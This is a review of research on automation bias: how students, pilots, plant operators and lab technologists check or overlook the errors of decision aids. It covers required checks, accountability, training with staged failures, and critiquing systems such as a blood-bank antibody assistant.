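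A required check would correct only a failure to look at the gauges, not a tendency to discount them. To find out which of these leads people to favour the computer, Skitka gave students written scenarios that described what the computer and the gauges each indicated. Before making any choices, the students had to answer questions showing that they understood both. They could not have failed to look, so if they still favoured the computer, they had to be discounting the gauges.

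### The engine fire on paper

Seventy students considered an emergency in which the computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to turn off. The computer and the gauges were each right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the nearest airport was close or far. (The report sometimes gives the highest reliability as 99%.) Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

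The average was 0.01, almost exactly neutral. With a standard deviation of 0.35, the margin of error runs from about −0.07 to 0.09, so students sided with the computer in roughly 46% to 55% of their choices. Unlike the null results of Study 2, this one is precise enough to rule out all but a small preference on average. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

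Individual students' scores were less neutral than the average, clustering around −0.33 and +0.33 with fewer in between. Skitka took this as a sign that some people prefer computers and others prefer gauges, but many students may have used their favourite source only to break ties. The computer was more reliable in 6 of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in 6, and the two were equally reliable in 6. A student who always followed the more reliable source and sided with the computer in every tie would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges 6 times, for a score of +0.33. Siding with the gauges in every tie instead would give a score of −0.33.

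If so, their preferences were mild, and did no harm where one source was clearly better. In the simulated flights, the gauges were clearly better, since they were always right and the students knew it. On this evidence, a student who had compared the two sources would have followed the gauges. Skitka concluded that students in the flights must have acted without comparing them.

### A car, a reactor and the bias towards action

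The aid in the simulated flights nearly always recommended an action, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or taking a different action. Skitka saw that students might therefore make commission errors because they prefer acting to not acting, regardless of which source recommends it. The engine scenario could not test this explanation, because both sources recommended turning an engine off.

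She therefore wrote two more scenarios. In one, 69 students imagined driving home late in a car with an on-board computer. For half, the computer reported that the engine was overheating and told them to stop, while the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer found none, even when the driver asked it to check again. In the other scenario, 61 students supervised a nuclear power plant where either the computer or the gauges indicated that the reactor was overheating. An emergency shutdown could leave thousands of residents without electricity for hours.

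Again students showed no overall preference for the computer, with averages of −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor. But the reactor average combines two strong preferences in opposite directions. When the computer recommended a shutdown, students followed it in 68% of their choices (an average of 0.36). When the gauges recommended one, students followed the gauges in 69% (an average of −0.38). They chose to shut the reactor down about equally often whichever source recommended it.

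The preference for action depended on what was at stake. Students were more inclined to shut down the reactor if overheating could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, they favoured stopping when the neighbourhood was safe, sometimes even if the signal to stop came from the less reliable source. They had no systematic preference when the neighbourhood was dangerous.

Much of what Skitka calls a bias here may be good sense. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, while gauges that are right 90% of the time report a normal reactor. If their errors are independent and overheating was as likely as not beforehand, the chance that the reactor is overheating is still 31%. Shutting it down is then the better choice if ignoring a real fault would be more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown, and a release of radioactivity is surely that bad. Following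 the more reliable source is the right rule only when both mistakes do equal harm. In a real plant overheating is rare, which would make the chance much lower, but Skitka gave the students no figure for how often it happens.

The bias towards action weakens the case that commission errors come from "failing to look". A student in the simulated flights could have read the aid's directive, seen that the gauge was normal and pressed the button just in case, since a wrong press did no visible harm. That student would have made a commission error after checking, without trusting computers more than other sources. Requiring the student to look at the gauge would not have prevented the error, though a penalty for needless presses might have. This explanation is less likely because the gauges were always accurate, which left no real uncertainty to guard against, but Skitka did not test it in the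 flights and recommended that future research do so.

### Why choices on paper are weak evidence about a cockpit

The scenarios removed almost everything that makes checking hard. Students had no target to track with a joystick and no needle that would return to normal after ten seconds. They read what both sources showed, so checking the gauges took no effort. They were also given each source's exact reliability, and because the percentages changed from one choice to the next while most of the story stayed the same, the format encouraged them to compare the numbers. A pilot has to estimate those numbers from experience, and the students in Study 1 had underrated their aid.

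Written descriptions also make the two sources equally prominent, whereas in a cockpit a flashing message draws more attention than a small dial. Someone who weighs two written descriptions fairly may still give too little weight to the dial while a warning light is on. Operators could therefore often discount the less prominent source under pressure, even if people rarely do so when reading at a desk.

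A third possibility is that people look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, which neither "failing to look" nor "discounting" describes very well. Skitka's comprehension questions ruled this out in the scenarios. Later experiments that recorded each check found people who had looked at the right information and still made the error. Researchers have not settled on one account of automation bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) address both a "cognitive heuristic" account and an "overtrust" account, a division that resembles Skitka's.

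The clearest reason for caution comes from Aviation Today's account of professional pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to justify a shutdown. Their answers were as sensible as those of Skitka's students, but did not match what the pilots had just done.

This contrast fits "failing to look" quite well, since pilots who know they need other evidence but act without it have probably not looked for it. But it also means the scenarios can't establish how people weigh evidence while flying.

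### Professional pilots, aircrews and accountability

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. They made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, expecting them to check more carefully if they might have to justify their decisions. This had no significant effect. However, pilots in either group who said they *felt* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other information and made fewer errors.

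Pilots who felt more accountable checked more and made fewer errors. This is one of the few direct links in this research between checking and errors, but it is only a correlation, which the researchers looked for after their planned comparison had failed. Conscientiousness, rather than accountability, may explain both the extra checking and the lower number of errors. An airline also can't order its pilots to feel responsible, only to justify their decisions.

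Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when explaining their decisions afterwards, tended to remember signs that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. Pilots may therefore sincerely report checks that never happened, which makes asking them an unreliable way to study checking. The false memories may also be a problem for Skitka's view that an aid does not distort how people process other information, but only if they formed during the flight, because then the message had changed what the pilots believed the instruments showed. A memory that formed later, while a pilot was looking for a justification, would not be evidence about the decision. The interviews can't show when the memories formed.

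The first experiment with professional aircrews ran alongside Study 2 at NASA's Ames Research Center. Two-person crews still made the errors, but the experiment had no solo pilots for comparison, so it couldn't measure whether the second pilot helped. *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell, 2001) compared professional crews with the solo pilots of the earlier work and found that the crews were no better protected. Neither a display prompt to verify nor training about automation bias had any effect.

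The failure of the training is the more important result, because training was the only remedy that had worked in Study 2. In 2000 Skitka still told Aviation Today that pointing out potential errors during training was the most immediate action available. Professionals may already know that instruments can contradict each other, and so would learn little from a warning. The effect on students was also statistically fragile. However, experiments with pilots are usually small, and this null result is open to the same doubts as the null results in Study 2.

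Accountability worked better with students. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had tested it as a remedy in two groups in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

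Expecting to have to explain a mistake makes skipping a check riskier for the operator personally, which a prompt does not do. It also adds no step to the work, although any extra checks it encourages will take time. The effect depends on what operators have to answer for. A pilot who must justify every delay, for example, has a reason to check less.

In the 2000 paper, Skitka and her co-authors also revised the account of commission errors, attributing them to a combination of failing to take other information into account and believing that the aid's judgement was superior. This belief is close to the discounting that the 1998 report had played down. If both causes are at work, a required check will prevent only some commission errors, and only an experiment can establish what proportion.

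### How the results led to the two proposals

Skitka's 1998 proposals rest on the stronger claim that people fail to look. Students in the flights could ignore both the instruction and the prompt, but in the scenarios they couldn't ignore either source, and the preference for the computer disappeared. This result made a required search a natural proposal. Less prominent aids were an equally natural one, since the scenarios had also described the gauges as prominently as the computer.

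But the scenarios both required students to read the two sources before choosing and made the sources equally prominent. Their even-handed choices could have come from the compulsory reading, the equal prominence or having plenty of time, and the results do not indicate which. The distinction matters in a cockpit because compulsory reading takes time with every directive, whereas a more prominent gauge takes almost none but might distract the pilot from a real warning.

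Skitka had not tested either remedy in the simulated flights when she proposed them. Testing them separately would have required at least two new versions of the simulated cockpit, one that locked the buttons until the student opened the relevant gauge, and one that left the buttons unlocked but made the aid's messages no more conspicuous than the gauge needles.

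## A simulated process plant that recorded every check

Skitka could only infer that people who followed a wrong directive had failed to look at the gauges. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured this directly in a simulated life-support plant, where participants had to click on a reading to see it and the computer logged every click. Some participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had skipped readings that contradicted it. But in one experiment, 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to verify it.

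### Readings behind a click

AutoCAMS simulates a space capsule whose life support normally runs by itself. Five subsystems keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range. When something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open, a red light comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to work out the cause, order the matching repair from a menu and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the light stays red and the manual work continues. Throughout, the operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

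Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three versions of a decision aid that displays a diagnosis as soon as the light comes on. The simplest only named the fault. Another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried them out once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis.

Everyone could see the tank levels, the flow rates and a history graph for each subsystem, but each appeared only after a click and disappeared 10 seconds later. Checking therefore took more work than glancing at one of Skitka's gauges.

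To score the operators' checks, the researchers first listed the steps that would confirm the diagnosis of each fault beyond doubt. The simplest faults needed two readings, and those of medium difficulty needed three or four. For the hardest, two readings still left two possible diagnoses, so the operator also had to make two changes to the system and see how it responded. The score was the share of these necessary steps that an operator completed between the alarm and the first repair order, so an operator who opened three of four necessary readings scored 75%. Readings that were useful but not essential counted only towards a second, looser score.

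The score measures what participants opened, not whether they compared it. Similar faults often differ only in how two readings relate to each other, but a participant who opened both without comparing them would still score 100%.

### What the aid gained and lost

The first of the two 2012 experiments had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. Three groups each used a different version of the aid, and the fourth worked without it. After a day of training, all four groups worked through five 40-minute blocks. In the middle three blocks, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one. The researchers had warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

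Students with the aid diagnosed nearly 100% of the 18 faults correctly, compared with 91% for those without it. They were also faster, averaging 21 seconds with the most automated aid and 28 with the other two. The unaided group took considerably longer, but Manzey and colleagues only plot its times and don't print the averages. Students with the aid also reported a lower workload, unlike Skitka's students. The aid in this plant therefore saved time and effort that a required check could use up.

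When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 students who had it (43%) followed its diagnosis. Only 1 of the 14 unaided students got the same fault wrong. The aid added about 1.6 correct diagnoses per student over the first 18 faults and lost about 0.36 on the last one. This loss offset 22% of the gain in accuracy, compared with 55% in the simulated cockpit. The share was smaller partly because the plant's aid failed on only 1 fault in 19, while Skitka's failed on 12 events in 100.

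### Opening everything and still following the aid

While the aid was right, students completed 93.5% of the necessary steps on average, and this share did not fall over the two hours. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, which was a sensible way to save effort.

The 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked about as much as the 24 who rejected it. Seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary step, but the other 11 had completed every one. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual.

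Manzey and colleagues inferred that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. They compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. A student who noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway would probably have paused over it first. The students could probably have interpreted the readings, since 13 of the 14 who worked without the aid did so correctly.

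Viewing time is thin evidence for what someone had in mind, however, and a person could dismiss a contrary reading quickly. In the second 2012 experiment, the researchers therefore asked. All 88 engineering students used the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis at the end, the simulation stopped and the student had to say which readings he or she had opened and how they related to each other. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment, explain how they used the log and the answers to sort the errors into three kinds:

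- **Incomplete checking.** The log shows that the person left at least one necessary reading unopened.
- **Looking without seeing.** The person opened every necessary reading but can't report correctly what they showed.
- **Discounting.** The person opened every necessary reading, reports the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped some of the necessary checks, four had looked at the readings without registering what they showed, and only one had discounted what he saw, though he could give no clear reason for doing so. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall every necessary reading.

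Three of the four students who had looked without seeing said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much lower. The flow would have been normal if the aid had been right. Their mistake resembles that of the professional pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had never been there. The students may have read the flow correctly and misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis, but they were questioned so soon afterwards that it seems more likely they never took it in. Four students are too few to establish which happened.

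The small number of people who discounted the information fits Skitka's scenario studies. But requiring operators to look would not obviously correct the errors of those who looked at the information but did not take it in.

### What forcing a screen open could prevent

Locking the repair menu until the operator had opened every necessary reading could only help operators who would otherwise have left one unopened. The share of errors made by these operators varied a lot between experiments.

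In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. Everyone had the diagnostic aid, so the study offers no comparison with unaided work. Students opened only 60% of the relevant readings on average, and 74% of the students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Those who rejected it had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it.

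| Experiment | Students with the aid | Readings or steps completed when the aid was right | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Share of these who had checked incompletely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 93.5% | 43% | 39% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 92% to 97% | 12.5% | 55% |

The 60% may come from a broader list of readings than the other two scores, so it isn't strictly comparable with them. The range in the last row covers two of the four groups, one of which had already seen the aid fail.

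A lock would have prevented at most 39% of the errors in the first 2012 experiment. Even then, 11 of the 42 aided students (26%) would still have ordered the wrong repair, compared with 7% of those working without the aid. The 42 students received 798 diagnoses in total. If everyone who opened the readings had understood them, a complete check would have prevented one error for every 44 diagnoses. A lock guarantees only that students open the readings, so it would have prevented at most one error for every 114 diagnoses.

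With Skitka's gauges, *q*, the chance that a check reveals the error, seemed close to 1. The readings in AutoCAMS contradicted the wrong diagnosis just as clearly, yet the benefit of forcing people to open them implies a *q* of at most 0.39. A high *q* therefore depends both on an accurate second source and on whether people take in what it shows.

Even 0.39 is probably too high, because it holds only if all seven students who had skipped a step would have read the screen carefully when the lock made them open it. They had already tried to save effort, so they may well have clicked through without paying attention.

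On the other hand, the lock would have added only a few clicks, because students were already completing 93.5% of the necessary steps. It would have added more time for the hardest faults, where confirming the diagnosis meant changing settings and watching the effect, which takes longer than opening a screen.

A stricter design could ask the operator to enter the readings before ordering the repair. In the second 2012 experiment, four of the five students who had opened everything could not report correctly what they had seen, so having to enter the readings might have stopped them from ordering the repair. But the computer would have to compare the entry with the actual value, because three of the four would presumably have entered a normal nitrogen flow. The Berlin researchers did not test such a design.

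### Experienced failures work better than warnings

All the students in these experiments had heard that the aid could fail, and many still made the error. Seeing the aid fail had a clearer effect than the warning.

The Berlin group first tested this with 24 participants in another experiment published in 2008. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others only heard that it could. In Bahner and colleagues' summary, those who had seen the failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants followed the wrong diagnosis in the test.

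In the second 2012 experiment, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis for their first fault. When it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The difference is only just statistically significant (exact test, p ≈ 0.05).

The log of their checks is better evidence. In the two groups that worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen the early failure completed 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for those who had not seen it. The early failure also lowered the students' trust in the aid. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they went on checking almost everything, without taking detectably longer.

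One staged failure therefore seems to have improved checking for at least two hours without adding a required step to each diagnosis. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If "prevent" means eliminate, the Berlin results are consistent with this, because two students still followed the second wrong diagnosis. But the results also show that the right kind of experience can weaken the bias.

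The benefit is limited to the kind of failure people have seen. Bahner and colleagues let half of their students discover during training that the aid had missed two of ten faults. In the later test, 18% of these students overlooked the first fault the aid failed to announce, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. They also opened readings more often when no alarm was on, about 19 times a minute instead of 14.

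However, they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly, and they followed the wrong one about as often as the others. Conversely, in the group's other 2008 experiment, wrong diagnoses during training led people to check diagnoses more but not to watch the plant more closely between alarms. Training would therefore have to include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses. It would also have to anticipate how the aid might fail, which is difficult.

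The students who had only heard a warning soon caught up. When the aid missed a second fault in the test, 22% of them overlooked it, almost the same share as in the trained group. Experiencing one missed fault had apparently taught them what the warning had not, but in a real plant, missing even one fault could be very expensive.

### Reliability, fatigue and how much the aid does

Trust rose among students who saw the aid succeed repeatedly, but a longer run of correct advice did not lead more students to follow a wrong diagnosis. In the second 2012 experiment, 6 of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 5 of 44 did so after 20. The researchers point out that this kind of carelessness usually develops over months or years, so two hours of correct advice is a weak test.

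Surprisingly, operators checked the aid more carefully when they were tired. The Berlin group had 32 students work with the aid once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night the students completed 97% of the necessary checks, compared with 92% during the day, and spent 22.7 seconds on them, compared with 19.6. The aid's only wrong diagnosis came in the second session, which half of the students did by day and half at night. Seven of the 16 students in the day session followed it, compared with one of the 16 in the night session.

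The researchers suggest that tired students knew they were at risk of making mistakes, so they took more care. The students reported greater effort at night and became slower at clicking on the icon. The slower clicks may reflect the extra checking or simply the lack of sleep. Students who volunteered for one night are not a good guide to operators who work nights every week.

The degree of automation changed how people checked, but had no detectable effect on how often they went wrong. In the first 2012 experiment, students with the most automated aid needed about 7 seconds less per fault than the others, although all three versions gave the same diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues attribute this to less checking, and for the hardest faults these students did skip more of the changes they needed to make to the system. But some of the 7 seconds may be time the other students spent finding the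 repair in a menu, since the most automated aid ordered the repair for its users.

Five of the 14 students with this aid followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the other two groups. With groups this small, only a very large difference would be detectable. The degree of automation did matter in an experiment with pilots by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues describe. An aid that identified the type of ice forming on an aircraft made pilots' decisions worse when it was wrong, and an aid that also recommended a response made them even worse.

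An earlier AutoCAMS experiment suggests one way to reduce the time operators lose by checking. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used an aid that acted on its own diagnosis after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. Participants spent more time checking with this aid than with one that left the actions to them. They could not save time by accepting the diagnosis quickly, because the aid would still wait. Manzey and colleagues warn that time pressure differed between the conditions and that practice had strong effects, so the fixed interval may not be the cause of the extra checking. The interval also delays every correct repair.

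People also check more when the task sounds more serious. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer showed 72 students blurred pictures for one second each, along with a cue about whether the picture contained the digit 3. The students won 10 points for a correct answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 2 points to see the picture again for three seconds. If a student would otherwise follow a cue that is right 80% of the time, a second look gains more than 2 points on average only if it corrects more than half of the cue's errors.

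This sum and the penalty for a mistake were the same for everyone, but students who believed they were screening for cancer took a second look more often than those who believed they were sorting types of tissue. The difference was mainly among students whose cue gave frequent false alarms. The second look was at the same picture, so it could correct a hasty judgment but gave them no independent information.

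### Checks on a hiring dashboard

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) logged checks in a hiring task. Participants chose job applicants using an AI-based dashboard that analysed the applications and made recommendations. Some participants received only general information about the system. Others also learned that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers recorded how long people spent on the pages, how often they clicked and how many pages they visited.

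People who did more of these things selected more suitable applicants. Required checks are meant to exploit this relationship, but conscientiousness may explain both the checking and the better results, as with the pilots who felt accountable. If so, making careless people click more would not help.

The effect of the warning gives some reason to suspect this. Participants who were warned about possible errors scored higher on some measures of checking and felt they had made better decisions, but according to *Check the box!*, they did not choose more suitable applicants. They may have looked at more information without taking more in, like the students in AutoCAMS, or the extra checking may have been too slight to improve their choices. The measures can't distinguish these explanations because they only count activity, so a participant could score highly by visiting many irrelevant pages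 without opening the information that would have exposed a bad recommendation.

Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more or increase the number of suitable applicants they chose. Skitka's students had made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy, but being accountable means expecting to justify a decision to someone, not just being told that the decision is yours.

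Kupfer and colleagues also varied how heavily the dashboard summarised the applicants' data. People spent less time on the more condensed page, and the researchers recommend less condensed displays to reduce automation bias. But a condensed page may take less time simply because it has less to read, so the shorter times alone do not show that people checked less carefully.

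## A blood-bank program that comments on the user's work instead of giving the answer

In the simulated cockpit and the simulated plant, the aid gave its answer first and the operator then had to check it. With the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA), which Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues developed for blood banks in the 1990s, the technologist works out the answer, and the program comments when a step is wrong or evidence is missing. Technologists who used it got significantly fewer test cases wrong than those without it, but they still had to do all the work themselves.

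Researchers call such programs critiquing systems. The user first proposes a decision, and the system then reviews it, points out risks and suggests improvements or alternatives (Hagglund, 1993, *Introducing expert critiquing systems*).

### Finding an antibody by ruling out the others

Red blood cells carry inherited markers called antigens. After a transfusion or a pregnancy, some people develop antibodies against antigens that their own cells lack. If they later receive blood with one of those antigens, the antibodies can destroy the donated cells, which is occasionally fatal. The blood bank therefore has to identify a patient's antibodies before choosing blood.

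To identify a patient's antibodies, a technologist tests the patient's serum or plasma against a panel of red cells with known antigens, as a hospital's *Antibody Identification Protocols* (2010) prescribe. If a cell carrying an antigen doesn't react, the patient probably has no antibody against it, and the technologist can rule that antibody out.

Someone who inherits an antigen from both parents usually has more of it on each cell than someone who inherits it from one. A weak antibody may react only with cells that carry this double dose, so the lack of a reaction with a single-dose cell is a poor reason to rule the antibody out.

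This invented case has only five cells and three possible antibodies, far fewer than a real one. The numbers are doses of each antigen.

| Cell | E | Fyᵃ | Jkᵃ | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

With a critiquing program, the work might go like this:

1. The technologist marks anti-Fyᵃ as ruled out, because cells 2 and 4 have a double dose of Fyᵃ and didn't react. This is correct, so the program displays nothing.
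2. The technologist marks anti-Jkᵃ as ruled out, because cells 2 and 5 carry Jkᵃ and didn't react. The program objects that both have only a single dose.
3. The technologist withdraws the mark and tests another cell, with a double dose of Jkᵃ and no E. It reacts, so the patient appears to have anti-Jkᵃ as well as anti-E.
4. The technologist marks both antibodies as the answer. The program objects that nobody has tested the patient's own red cells for E and Jkᵃ. People rarely make antibodies against antigens they carry themselves, so finding either antigen there would cast doubt on the answer.
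5. The patient's cells turn out to lack both antigens, and the technologist confirms the answer.

Without the objection in step 2, the technologist would probably have stopped at anti-E, which explains every reaction in the table. The blood bank would then have looked for donors without E, most of whom would have carried Jkᵃ.

Step 4 requires an independent source. The panel tests the patient's serum, while the last test uses a different reagent to test the patient's red cells. A weak antibody or a misread panel would not affect the red-cell test. Both tests could still be wrong if someone had put the wrong patient's name on both tubes.

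### Technologists with and without the critiques

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, report an experiment in which two groups of medical technologists solved four cases. The group that used the program with its critiques had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate across the four cases than the group with no decision support (p < 0.000005). The full evaluation appeared in 1999.

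A p-value that small leaves little doubt that the critiques helped with these cases, but it doesn't measure how much they helped. Because the experiment compared critiques with no help, it can't show whether the same program would have done better or worse by giving its answer.

The program's knowledge did not fully cover one of the four cases. Even there, the technologists with the critiques did better, although this was only a trend. In Skitka's cockpit study, by contrast, students did much worse with the aid than without it when its directives were wrong.

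The comparison somewhat favors the critiquing program. When such a program has gaps in its knowledge, it may fail to comment, which leaves the technologist in the same position as one working without it. A wrong directive, however, can lead the operator to do the wrong thing. A fairer test would use a critiquing program that objects to correct steps and count how often people gave in. One case is also very little evidence about how people cope with the many ways a program's knowledge can fall short.

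*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, apparently from 1996 but put online in 2020) comes closer to comparing critiques with automation. Each of 32 certified technologists used a computer that either completed parts of the analysis on request or criticised their steps as they did the whole analysis themselves. Technologists made 29% more errors when the computer completed parts of the analysis.

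The 29% is a relative figure, meaning that technologists with the automatic steps made about 13 errors for every 10 made by those with the critiques. This pilot study had no unaided group, so the automatic steps may still have been better than no computer. The study suggests that the order of work matters even when the user has to ask for the computer's help.

Errors like those in these experiments may be rare in ordinary laboratory work. *Procedural errors in antibody identification* (2020) describes a review of 1,057 cases over one year. Staff failed to follow the protocol in 41 of them (3.88%), but none ended with the wrong antibody, so the true rate of misidentification is probably below one in 350. The rate could be higher in laboratories with less experienced staff, and a review can overlook a wrong answer that nobody had reason to question. Even so, a program that greatly improves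 accuracy on difficult test cases could prevent very few misidentifications in routine work.

A critic could be useful more often for the procedural errors. Suppose it catches 90% of them and wrongly objects in 5% of the cases without one. In 1,000 cases, it would raise about 35 correct objections and 48 mistaken ones. Because fewer than half would be correct, technologists would have to consider each objection before accepting it. But they would have only about 83 to consider, whereas a rule to verify every recommendation would require 1,000 checks.

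### Why a comment is easier to judge than an answer

Guerlain and colleagues attribute the result on the difficult case to the work the technologist has already done when the comment appears. The computer can monitor the technologist's reasoning for errors, and the technologist has a basis for judging the computer's. A technologist who has just crossed off anti-Jkᵃ because of cell 2 knows which cell to look at when the program flags that step, while one who receives a finished answer would first have to reconstruct the steps that led to it.

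The technologist also has an answer to defend. Agreeing with an ordinary aid is the quickest way to finish, but a program that critiques the user's work gives no answer to copy, and an objection applies to only one step. This makes the aid less "loud" in Skitka's sense without making its message smaller or dimmer. Interfaces that make people answer before they see AI advice also put the person's answer first, but they then show the AI's complete answer.

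A critiquing program can also work with less knowledge than one that gives the answer. An overview by DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends critiquing programs for fields where it is impractical to give a program complete knowledge, or where users don't want the program to decide for them. The rule about single doses, for example, is useful even in a program that couldn't solve the whole case.

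But a user who gets used to the program's objections may start to treat their absence as approval. A technologist who relies on the program to catch hasty exclusions could become hastier, and would then make omission errors by missing mistakes the program has no rule for. The trend on the difficult case suggests that this didn't happen there, but four cases are hardly enough for the habit to form. Years of daily use give a technologist much more opportunity to acquire it.

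### Thirty pilots and a route round the storm

An earlier experiment gives a better idea of what people lose when the computer proposes an answer before they have thought about the problem. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), 30 airline pilots rerouted an aircraft that was heading for bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each worked through the same four cases with one of three versions of a planning program.

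In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map by clicking navigation points in turn, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and suitable altitudes. In another version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The most automated version had all these functions and also displayed a recommended route as soon as it detected a problem. Ten pilots used each version, and all of them could look at the same weather information.

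In the first case, a single line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and all 30 pilots went north of it. In each group with route-finding, nine of the ten pilots chose the computer's route. Only two of the ten who sketched chose it, while six stayed further from the storm. Four of the ten who sketched had also drawn a route to the south, which none of the other 20 pilots did.

Layton and colleagues traced the difference to the moment when the pilots who sketched had to zoom in to draw the next leg. Seeing how close one option passed to the storm made them ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable, so the narrower search did no harm in this case.

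The next two cases tested the same designs when the computer's proposal was good and when it was poor.

| Version | Case 2, good proposal: did not take the better route | Case 3, poor proposal: took the poor route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Computer finds a route on request | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Computer proposes a route at once | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

In Case 2 the storm looked smaller to the south, but the winds favoured a northern route. Four of the pilots who sketched went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the ten never opened the map of the winds.

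In Case 3 the computer treated the forecast as certain, so it proposed a route to the east, between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together. A route to the west was better, and the version of the program that worked on request would find it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

The difference in Case 3 is the best remembered, but it comes from very few pilots, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it. If the designs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 1 in 10 against 4 in 10 about 30% of the time. There is stronger evidence that route-finding helped in Case 2 (p < 0.044 across the three groups).

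The early recommendation did not always narrow the search, either. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots who received it planned routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who sketched. Several drew the western route and rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence on its last third. They then chose the eastern route without examining it as critically. At least one later said he preferred the western route after all.

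Requiring a second source would have helped these pilots little, because they had already looked at an alternative but lacked a fair comparison. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for such errors, because a designer can't learn from it which part of the pilot's thinking went wrong.

Unlike a critic, the sketching program returned figures for whatever the pilot drew but never flagged a problem. In Case 2, a critic with access to the winds could have shown the four pilots that a northern route would save 8 minutes. But faulty knowledge in the program can still cause harm when the user goes first. In Case 3, a critic that flagged any turbulence would have given pilots one more reason to reject the western route.

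The trade-off depends heavily on how often the computer is wrong. Suppose that its proposal is poor in 1 storm out of 100, and that the differences in the table are exact. Over 1,000 storms, immediate proposals would prevent 396 inefficient routes and add 3 dangerous ones. For each additional dangerous route, 132 flights would save 8 minutes each, or nearly 18 hours in total. That isn't worthwhile if the dangerous route carries even a small risk of losing the aircraft, but it could be if pilots usually notice the danger on the way and turn aside.

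### A statement about ice or an order to act

An aid that gives its output first can still leave more of the decision to the user. Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001) compares a status display, which reports a condition, with a command display, which shows the pilot how to respond.

The aid was a simulated "smart icing system". Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) propose using the entire aircraft as an ice sensor by measuring in real time how ice affects its performance and handling. A pilot needs to know where the ice is, because a stall caused by ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite response to one caused by ice on the wings.

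Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches that involved icing. Nine had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had neither. The experimenters also varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

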